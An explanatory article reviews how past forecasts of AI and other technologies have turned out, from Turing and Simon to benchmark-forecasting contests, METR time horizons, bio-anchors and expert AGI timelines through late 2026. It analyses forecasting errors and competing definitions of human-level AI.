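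In Mullins's 2018 data, 236 of the 423 forecasts eventually came true, on average about a year earlier than predicted. The average excludes the other 187. Some of those were forecasts that a situation would continue, which can't be late, but many were for things that hadn't arrived. Mullins also removed 12 outliers that appear to have come true more than 23 years late. Adding back only those 12, at 23 years late each, would move the average from a year early to slightly late.

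The cost curves have a milder version of the same problem. The Oxford researchers left out technologies whose costs showed no clear improvement, and products that fail early rarely leave a long price record. Their error ranges therefore apply to technologies that are already improving, and a forecaster doesn't know whether a new technology will be one of them.

When some patients are still alive at the end of a medical trial, statisticians record that each survived at least as long as the trial followed them. Dropping these patients would make the treatment look worse than it is. Forecasts that haven't yet come true can be recorded the same way, so Clarke's fusion-powered factories would go into the data as at least 26 years late.

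## How past predictions about AI have turned out

Researchers have been forecasting human-level AI since 1950. Until it exists, a predicted date can be shown to be too early but not too late, so a list of failed forecasts makes the forecasters look more optimistic than they were. Forecasts of narrower achievements, such as beating the world chess champion, can turn out too early or too late, and since 2021 researchers have run contests to score them.

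### Forecasts from 1950 to 1973

In 1950 Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer with 10⁹ bits of storage (125 megabytes) would play his imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes of typed questions. Many home computers had about that much memory in 2000, but no program played that well. In 2014 a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy fooled 10 of 30 judges, though the pose gave the judges a reason to excuse its mistakes.

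A language model passed the test more clearly in 2025, when Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, had interrogators chat with a person and a model at the same time for five minutes. Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was told to play a character. So Turing's forecast came true about 25 years late. He was more cautious about a harder test with no questions barred, and said on BBC radio in 1952 that it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood a chance.

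The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference hoped that ten scientists could make a significant advance in one summer. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes their proposal among its five cases. Herbert Simon made four predictions for the next ten years in a speech on 14 November 1957, which he wrote with Allen Newell and which was published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). The table lists these four with two later predictions.

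| Forecast | Due | What happened, and how |
|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion (Simon and Newell, 1957) | 1967 | Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by examining about 200 million positions a second |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem (same) | 1967 | In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, a problem in algebra from the 1930s, after days of searching |
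| A computer will write music that critics value (same) | 1967 | By the 1990s David Cope's program could imitate Bach by recombining fragments of his work, though critics disagreed about its merit |
| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs, or statements about them (same) | 1967 | It hasn't happened, although psychologists often use computer models |
| Machines will be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do" (Simon, 1965) | 1985 | It hasn't happened |
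| "Within a generation" the problem of creating AI "will substantially be solved" (Marvin Minsky, 1967) | 1990s | It didn't happen by then, and later progress came largely from neural networks |

Simon and Newell were extrapolating from about two years of work, including a program that had proved dozens of theorems from a logic textbook. They also expected machines to handle, "in a visible future", every kind of problem that people had applied their minds to (Conversable Economist, *1957 When Machines That Think Learn and Create Arrived*, 2020). The next March, the mathematician Richard Bellman sent the journal that had published their predictions a sarcastic reply with advice for people who make predictions (partly reprinted in Acquisition Talk, *General AI and the principle of optimism*, 2019). When the ten years ended, the best chess programs were still well below master level (AGIRecord,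 *Herbert A. Simon and Allen Newell*).

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that these early successes wouldn't extend to harder problems. People notice what matters in a situation without checking every detail, and he doubted that explicit rules could reproduce this. He was right about the programs of his day, which made slow progress on language and vision for decades. Computers now do both well, but they use networks that learn from examples, so his criticism of hand-written rules has held up better than his doubts about computers. He had also written that no program could play even amateur chess, but a program from MIT beat him in 1967.

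In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He reported that no part of the field had produced the major impact its researchers had promised, and blamed a "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Scientists had written to him that all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s and that machines might exceed human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill was right to doubt both dates. Britain cut most of its AI funding after his report. The combinatorial explosion was less of a barrier than he thought, because a neural network can learn which possibilities are worth searching. AlphaGo used this method to beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

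### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

The most cited study of predicted dates for human-level AI is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It draws on a literature search by two researchers at the Singularity Institute, now called MIRI, who found 257 predictions about AI since 1950, 95 of which gave a date. Stuart Armstrong reduced each dated prediction to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which someone gave AI a 50% chance of arriving, or the median estimate of a group of experts. If people gave a date only for a somewhat weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date.

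The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Of the 62 predictions counted as expert, 21 were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, as were 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions had already failed, and these had been for dates similarly far ahead. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else. They also found little support for the joke that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

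A sample of fifteen failed predictions is small, and it can't include recent twenty-year predictions, since one made in 2000 could not have failed by 2012. The clustering of predictions around twenty years is more worrying. If people in 1970, 1990 and 2010 all expected human-level AI in twenty years, the first two groups were wrong and the third may have been repeating their mistake.

The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the published spreadsheet had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil, Hans Moravec and Rodney Brooks were in both groups, because they were counted as non-experts when they gave reasons for their predictions. Armstrong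 and Sotala both agreed that the finding was an error.

Armstrong then sorted the predictions by the predictor's field. Among people working on AGI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Half of the last group's predictions were for more than 75 years ahead. So the predictions still cluster, but less strongly, and the groups differ. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, so the difference doesn't show that AGI researchers know more.

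The data also overrepresent people who published a date. In 1972 Donald Michie polled 67 British and American computer scientists, and most of them thought human-level AI would take more than forty years. That poll seems to count as only one of the 95 predictions. If each answer had counted separately, the forecasts of the early 1970s would look much less optimistic.

### Forecasts with numbers attached

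In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, set up a contest in which professional forecasters predicted AI scores on four benchmarks, or standard tests, with a $5,000 prize pool for each question. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. Steinhardt (2022) reported in *AI forecasting one year in* that the actual result was 50.3%.

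The forecasts were also too low on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams (57.1% forecast, about 68% actual), and slightly too low on recognising actions in videos. But progress was slower than forecast on classifying pictures altered to fool the model. Steinhardt had paid another team of forecasters, chosen for their good record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would pass 50.3% by then.

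Google's model Minerva raised the record score on the MATH dataset from about 7% to 50.3% in one step, and Google published the result on the date the forecasts were for. If Google had published a day later, a forecast of 12.7% would have been slightly too high. The error for a single date can therefore depend on luck, but longer-range forecasts were also too low. In 2021 the same forecasters expected 52% by mid-2025, but the Metaculus forecasting question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (Barnett, 2021) resolved at 94.8% in January 2025.

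Some forecasters learned from the first year. Steinhardt published his own forecasts in July 2022, and the results a year later were close to the middle of his ranges. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), he judged that the Metaculus crowd did about as well as he did and that professional generalist forecasters did worse.

#### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in AI or other risks and some of them "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general questions. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

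| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |

The median superforecaster had expected AI to reach a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert had expected it in 2030. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for gold.

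All four misses came from unexpectedly fast progress in language models, so they aren't independent evidence. The same forecasters overestimated another technology, carbon removal. They expected machines to remove 0.32 or 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, depending on the group, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters were no more accurate than a rule that extended the current trend.

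#### Forecasts for 2025 and later

By 2025, people who followed AI closely were making much better benchmark forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts of 421 people, half of whom expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard math problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their median forecast was too high for the programming test SWE-bench Verified (88%, against a result of 80.9%) and too low for Cybench, a set of cybersecurity challenges (62%, against a result of 82%).

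A panel of experts was too cautious again in spring 2026. METR, a research organisation, measures AI models by the length of the software tasks they can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled human would take. At an 80% success rate, the best model managed 1.5 hours in April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that a model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

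The same panel had also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The median expert gave this a 20.4% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040 (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026 (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Anthropic's model Claude (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). The proof runs to 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct a day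 later (2026, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*).

Neither solution counts for scoring yet, because the question requires the Clay institute to accept a solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years between publication and acceptance. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster, explains in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* that he gave only a 2% chance for 2027 because of this rule. That forecast will score almost perfectly even though AI had solved two of the problems by 2026. He gave 40% for 2030, partly because Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said in early 2025 that a solution might be a year and a half away. Hassabis was about right on the date, although another company found the first solution.

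In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem where nobody could predict when it would be solved, because it needed new insight and not just more work. They thought the arrival of human-level AI would be at least as hard to predict if it also needed new insights, because nobody could say in advance what those insights were.

### Milestones in surveys of AI researchers

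AI Impacts has surveyed researchers about specific tasks as well as human-level AI. In 2016, 352 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences estimated when AI would have an even chance of doing each task. Several of those dates have now arrived, and AI reached one milestone decades earlier than estimated.

| Task | Median forecast in 2016 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | About 2022 | Missed: robots could fold laundry in 2025, but more slowly |
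| Write simple, readable Python programs | About 2024 | Language models could do it by about 2022 |
| Write a high-school essay that would get a high grade | About 2026 | Language models could do it by about 2023 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | In 2025 DeepSeek's model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90 |

Later surveys did not always improve on the first one. In 2022 the median forecast for writing simple Python was later than before, at about 2027, although models could already do much of it. The next year the median was 2025. Judges can also disagree about whether AI has achieved these tasks, for example whether an essay deserves a high grade.

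### Driverless cars and radiologists

When California legalised testing of driverless cars in September 2012, Google's Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a fleet of cars without steering wheels by 2021, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017. In 2019 Musk expected more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. Ford gave up in 2022, and Tesla launched its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, initially with an employee in each car.

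Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. If that counts as fulfilling Brin's prediction, he was three years too early. In early 2026 Waymo was providing about 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. But driverless cars provided only 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and ride-hailing is a small share of driving. Experts on the institute's panel expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland expected 2.2%, because he assumed that the share would double each year while companies dealt with regulators city by city.

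Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto in November 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, though he allowed it might take ten. Those ten years have passed, and hospitals still employ and train radiologists. In 2025 American programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and American regulators had by then approved hundreds of AI products for the field. That year Hinton told The New York Times that he had spoken too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

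Programs matched specialists at detecting particular conditions in carefully chosen sets of images. Many then did worse on images from other hospitals, and each covered only a few of the things a radiologist looks for. Reading images is also only part of a radiologist's job. One study that followed radiologists at three hospitals found that it took 36% of their time. Much of the rest went to talking with doctors and patients, supervising scans and teaching.

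For either forecast to come true, AI had to handle both typical and rare cases. A car that handles 99.9% of situations correctly still isn't safe without a driver, but failures in the remaining 0.1% barely affect average accuracy on a test.

### Whether the errors have changed direction

AI forecasts seem to have shifted from too optimistic to too cautious around 2022. The shift is usually dated to around 2012, when deep learning took off, but the predictions about cars and radiologists came after that and were too early. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus, which found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred. The first clear run of forecasts that were too cautious starts with the results of 2022.

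Some forecasts made before 2012 also gave dates that were much too late. In 1997 the astrophysicist Piet Hut told The New York Times that a computer might need a hundred years to beat people at Go, but it took 19.

The type of task explains the pattern better than the date does. Since 2022 AI has mostly beaten forecasts on work with text, code and mathematics, where models have plenty of examples and a computer can often check the answer. Forecasts that machines would act reliably in the physical world, or that industries would reorganise around them, have more often been too early. But the median forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks, so we can't assume the next forecast will be too low.

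### What benchmark surprises imply about human-level AI

Human-level AI has to do the whole range of cognitive tasks, so it arrives only when machines gain the last of the necessary abilities. Suppose a forecaster expects machines to master mathematics in 2035, programming in 2032, and running a long project with other people in 2050. If the first two arrive nine years early, the forecast for human-level AI is still 2050 unless the surprise leads the forecaster to revise the date for long projects.

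People have often assumed that a machine with one impressive human ability would have the others too. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence, and might get bored with chess. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, could only play chess.

A forecaster can also expect rapid progress on tests and still think human-level AI is far off. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected machines to outperform all workers by 2030 did no better on the benchmark questions than people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, there was no clear link between accuracy on short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. The experts who underestimated METR's results in spring 2026 expected AGI around 2050, but their error on those results doesn't show how far off that date is.

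How fast AI seems to be progressing also depends on which tasks are chosen. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra made ten forecasts for the year, which she scored in August in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI had already solved the hardest problem in that year's olympiad, which she had considered 80% likely. It had also done mathematics good enough for a top journal, though perhaps not written the paper unaided, and she had given that only a 20% chance. She had thought it 80% likely that an AI agent could organise a child's birthday party for about 20 guests by the end of the year, but couldn't tell whether one had. Planning a wedding for 100 was clearly still out of reach. Cotra estimated that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, but noted that she had chosen tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which favours AI.

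Still, the surprises are some evidence of real progress. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion at the end of 2025, nearly twice the $16 billion that Epoch AI's unusually bullish forecasters had expected, although they had started from a slightly outdated figure. Customers presumably pay for useful work, not test scores. The Riemann hypothesis wasn't a benchmark either, since nobody knew the answer in advance. People can no longer argue that human-level AI is distant because machines can't produce new mathematics, though doubts about whether machines could manage a wedding have not yet been answered.

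## Current models, expert forecasts and what AI systems can now do

Forecasts of when human-level AI will be built usually use one of three methods. The first starts from how long researchers have already tried and failed to build it. The second compares the computing power available for AI with what a brain uses, and the third extends a trend in the tasks that AI systems can do. The first method gives much later dates than the other two, mainly because it ignores what researchers have learned about AI in that time.

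### A starting estimate from seventy years of failure

In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for estimating the chance of something that has never happened. Applied to human-level AI, the rule assumes that the chance of building it is the same each year, and that at the start every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. Each year of failure makes the high values less plausible. After *n* years of failure, the chance of success is 1/(*n* + 2) in the next year and *k*/(*n* + *k* + 1) within the next *k* years. Researchers have been trying for 70 years, since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, so the rule gives a chance of 10/81, or about 12%, within the next ten years and 50% by 2097.

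The rule gives absurd answers for a new problem. In 1956, with no failures yet, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% in the first ten, which is more optimistic than even Herbert Simon was.

In 2021 Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, replaced the 50% with a first-year chance based on comparable past cases, or reference classes. These included ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, developments that transformed work and society, and well-known mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had found that a notable conjecture took about 117 years to have an even chance of being settled, or roughly 0.6% a year. Davidson's central estimate for the first year of AI research was lower, at 1 in 300. Each year without AGI adds one to the 300, so after 64 years the annual chance was 1 in 364, and the chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036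 was about 4%.

Counting calendar years doesn't account for how many more people work on AI now than in 1956. Davidson's central estimate for 2036 rose to about 8% when he counted research effort instead, and to about 15% when he counted computing power. His final estimates were 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100.

These estimates account for how long researchers have tried, but not for what AI systems can do. Laplace's rule would give the same 12% to a 70-year search that had made no progress. Davidson meant his figures as a starting point to combine with other evidence, and there is now a lot of it. The conjectures have also become a stranger reference class since AI began to settle them.

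### From the brain's computation to a date

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, published a much more detailed forecast in a draft report on "biological anchors". Like Kokotajlo's essay, it was about transformative AI, which needn't match people at everything. The method goes roughly like this:

1. Take Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain, and allow ten times as much for a machine that is less efficient.
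2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a machine. This depends on the number of training examples and on how long the machine has to work before anyone can tell whether it did well.
3. Make the same estimate from other biological quantities, such as the computation in one human childhood or in the whole of animal evolution, and give each a weight.
4. Project how fast chips get cheaper, algorithms improve and companies raise their spending.
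5. Find the year when somebody could afford the training run.

The second step makes a large difference to the estimate. In round numbers, a machine that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s and needs 10¹⁵ examples would take 10³¹ FLOP to train if each example lasted a second, 10³⁵ if each lasted about three hours, and more than 10³⁸ if each lasted a year. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10²³.

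Cotra's weighted average gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by the early 2050s. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares her inputs with what has happened since. Her projections of spending and chip prices were quite close. Her largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she expected to make training 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her to project that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

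Going from 10²³ to 10³⁵ FLOP takes 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one, so the date moves from 2042 to 2032. (Cotra's own date was later than 2042, partly because she expected growth in spending to slow.)

The 30% came mainly from a single paper on image recognition, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 network, halved every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers couldn't tune their methods on a system that didn't exist yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become easy. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model.

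In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Davidson's 2023 update of the model, which includes AI helping with AI research, and got a date of 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting because correcting one or two inputs was enough to get a sensible answer. But Crox chose the inputs after seeing the data, and nobody can check the 2030 date yet. It looks sensible mostly because it matches what well-informed people now expect, and they have been watching the same trends.

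The original model was also overconfident, giving less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that it used single values for quantities such as the rate of algorithmic progress, when ranges would have shown how much its forecast depended on them.

### Extending METR's time horizons

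METR measures what AI models can do without comparing them to the brain. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has AI models attempt the same tasks. Researchers fit a curve to each model's success rate against the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the best model in March 2025 had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January, METR (2026) revised its tasks and got the same long-run doubling time, 196 days. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported in November that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were now doubling faster, about every 3.6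 months.

A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year. Getting from 27 hours to 2,000 takes just over six doublings, which would happen in autumn 2028 at the recent pace or in spring 2030 at the older one.

But a year-long horizon may not amount to human-level AI. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) explained that all the tasks are self-contained and involve no back-and-forth with a person, whereas most human projects that last months involve other people. So there is no right answer to whether a three-year horizon would mean doing a three-year project with a manager's usual feedback or doing the whole job alone. METR also noted that AGI would arguably have an infinite horizon, in which case the horizon's growth must speed up at some point. Forecasts that include such a speed-up are very sensitive to its exact shape, on which there is little data.

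Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked the trend by reanalysing data on 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, so the recent growth in time horizons isn't an artefact of the flat difficulty within that range.

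Estimates of how long the tasks take people are also uncertain, because some tasks had few human attempts and nobody completed some of them. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that allowing for this changes the doubling time by less than 10%. However, a systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a reported horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. At the recent pace, an error that large would shift an extrapolated date by only about four months.

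### What AI systems could do by late 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the aim by trying things. The puzzles were meant to measure how well a system handles something new, which critics had long called the main weakness of language models. When the ARC Prize Foundation released them in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle and the best models scored under 1%. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the same standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The 30-point gap between Astra's scores suggests that some of the remaining failures came from the software around the model.

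AI has produced mathematical results besides those on the two Millennium Prize Problems and the Exponential Time Hypothesis. In early November, a research system running an unreleased Anthropic model proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which limits how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Mowshowitz also reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

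On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) reports that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It solved or made progress on about 9% of them, which would be an extraordinary record for a mathematician. A success rate that low would be poor in work such as accounting, but mathematics can tolerate it because people or proof-checking programs can discard the failures.

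AI systems are also completing larger software projects. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising. Genewein and colleagues mention another system that found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Both jobs are very large, but a computer can check much of the result by running the program.

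### What AI systems still do badly

AI is much less impressive on tasks where nobody can check the answer quickly. For its November update, METR asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff judged the results and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can't easily train models on work whose quality is a matter of judgement, such as these tasks or managing a company.

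**Reliability without supervision.** A 50% success rate is useful only if somebody checks the work. Kwa and colleagues found that the tasks models could complete 80% of the time were about a fifth as long as those they could complete half the time, and that models did much worse on "messier" tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that an AI agent might have a roughly constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. If so, a model that succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about 23 minutes or less.

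Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He estimated that the best models should have had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September. On real work, the horizon was about 12 minutes at OpenAI, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes at Google. The 26.7-hour figure is extrapolated from a general index of AI ability, but even if the true figure was nearer five hours, it would still be about 25 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data. Some of the tasks that employees give to AI may also be impossible, which would make the real-work figures too low.

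Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own office, and that none met the standard it expects of its employees. Epoch hires skilled researchers, so this standard is higher than what an ordinary adult could meet, but the tasks are much more like a real job than puzzles are.

A new employee makes mistakes, gets corrected and is much better after six months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after release. The model can keep notes or reread earlier conversations, but this is more like leaving instructions for a series of temporary workers than training one person. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this limitation was the main reason companies hadn't replaced more staff with AI. He gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032.

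Robots can fold laundry and drive taxis in some cities, but no robot can do the range of things that an untrained adult does around a house. This limitation matters a great deal for definitions of human-level AI based on most paid work, but not for those that cover only cognitive tasks.

### Whether human-level AI has already arrived

The argument that human-level AI has already arrived is stronger than it was in 2023. Current models can write, program, translate, prove theorems and take on unfamiliar puzzles. A person with that range of abilities would be the most accomplished alive. The models have weak spots, but so do people, and a brilliant mathematician who can't plan a wedding still has human-level intelligence. On this view, critics keep changing the standard to whatever AI can't do yet.

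In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI, which he defines as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with people and most whole jobs. Even so, he finds that the model falls well behind people on important parts of many tasks, though no longer because of simple errors.

| Definition | Position in December 2026 |
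|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Norvig: can take on tasks nobody directly trained it for | Met, in their view since 2023 |
| Mollick: most experts' level at most intellectual computer tasks | Almost met, in his view |
| Legg's minimal AGI: typical human tasks, then months of expert probing | Not met, since testers still find weak spots |
| OpenAI's charter: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Not met, since much of that work is physical or depends on dealing with people |
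| Hassabis's Einstein Test: deriving general relativity from 1911 science | Nobody has shown a system that passes |

Current models fall short of human-level AI if the term means doing the range of cognitive tasks that people do. A mathematician who can't plan a wedding could learn to, whereas a model would need its developers to retrain it or someone to write it better instructions. But a yes or no answer to whether current models are human-level depends mostly on how one defines the term.

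### Why tasks and jobs get different dates

AI Impacts has asked published AI researchers about human-level AI. Some were asked when unaided machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others when machines could do this for every *occupation*. The table gives the years by which the combined answers reached a 50% chance.

| Survey | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation |
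|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made of tasks, so a machine that could do every task could do every occupation. The forecast dates for the two should therefore be about the same, but in the latest of these surveys they are 69 years apart. Slow adoption can't explain the gap, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them.

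The most likely explanation is that people picture different things. "Every task" suggests a list of separate exercises, like those in AI benchmarks. The other version first asked about particular jobs, such as surgeon, and asked respondents to name one that would be among the last to be automated, so they were already thinking about the hardest cases. A job also consists of many tasks that all have to go right, which is easy to forget when thinking about tasks one at a time. If a machine had an independent 95% chance of managing each of 20 tasks, it would manage all of them only 36% of the time.

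Neither date is very reliable, because such a small change in wording moves it by decades. The shift between surveys is more informative, because the wording stayed the same. Between 2022 and 2023, one date moved 13 years earlier, after hardly changing in the previous six years. The other moved 48 years earlier, after moving later over the same six years. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. About 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 replied, before any of the achievements of 2025 and 2026.

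An AGI question on the forecasting platform Metaculus requires one system to pass a two-hour Turing test, do well on exams and programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours noted in a March 2025 review that the forecasters' middle date had been about fifty years away in 2020 and was 2031 by the end of 2024. The car task makes these conditions harder to meet than a purely cognitive definition of AGI, but they are easier in one respect, because none of them requires months of independent work.

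By contrast, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel still expected AGI around 2050 in spring 2026.

### Legg and Hassabis beside the sceptics

Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026) reports that Legg puts the chance above 50% and gives 65% as a provisional figure. His Google DeepMind colleague Demis Hassabis said in October that AGI was two to three years away. The two forecasts are compatible, since Hassabis means a more demanding kind of AGI.

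Legg's deadline is 13 months away. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will reach about 330 hours by then, or two months of full-time work. That would be long enough for most of the separate cognitive tasks an ordinary person does. His forecast depends more on whether judgement, reliability and learning improve as fast as performance on work that a computer can check.

Both men help run a company that would gain from being close to AGI, so their forecasts are partly advertising. The forecasts also contain some information, because both men see unreleased models and internal results that outsiders don't.

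The sceptics disagree with them for different reasons. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents, mostly researchers, thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Developers now do much more than scale up, so these respondents weren't forecasting that AGI is far away, and many of them might answer differently today. Patel chose 2032, only a few years later than Hassabis's date, because AI systems lack one specific ability. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread over decades, told MIT Technology Review that the poor results on METR's open-ended tasks didn't surprise him. Even Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg, accept that current methods may reach their limits by the end of the decade.

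Alexander says that serious forecasts for human-level AI currently range from the late 2020s to the 2040s, and that later dates come mostly from people who expect current methods to fail.

### Whether AI is speeding up its own development

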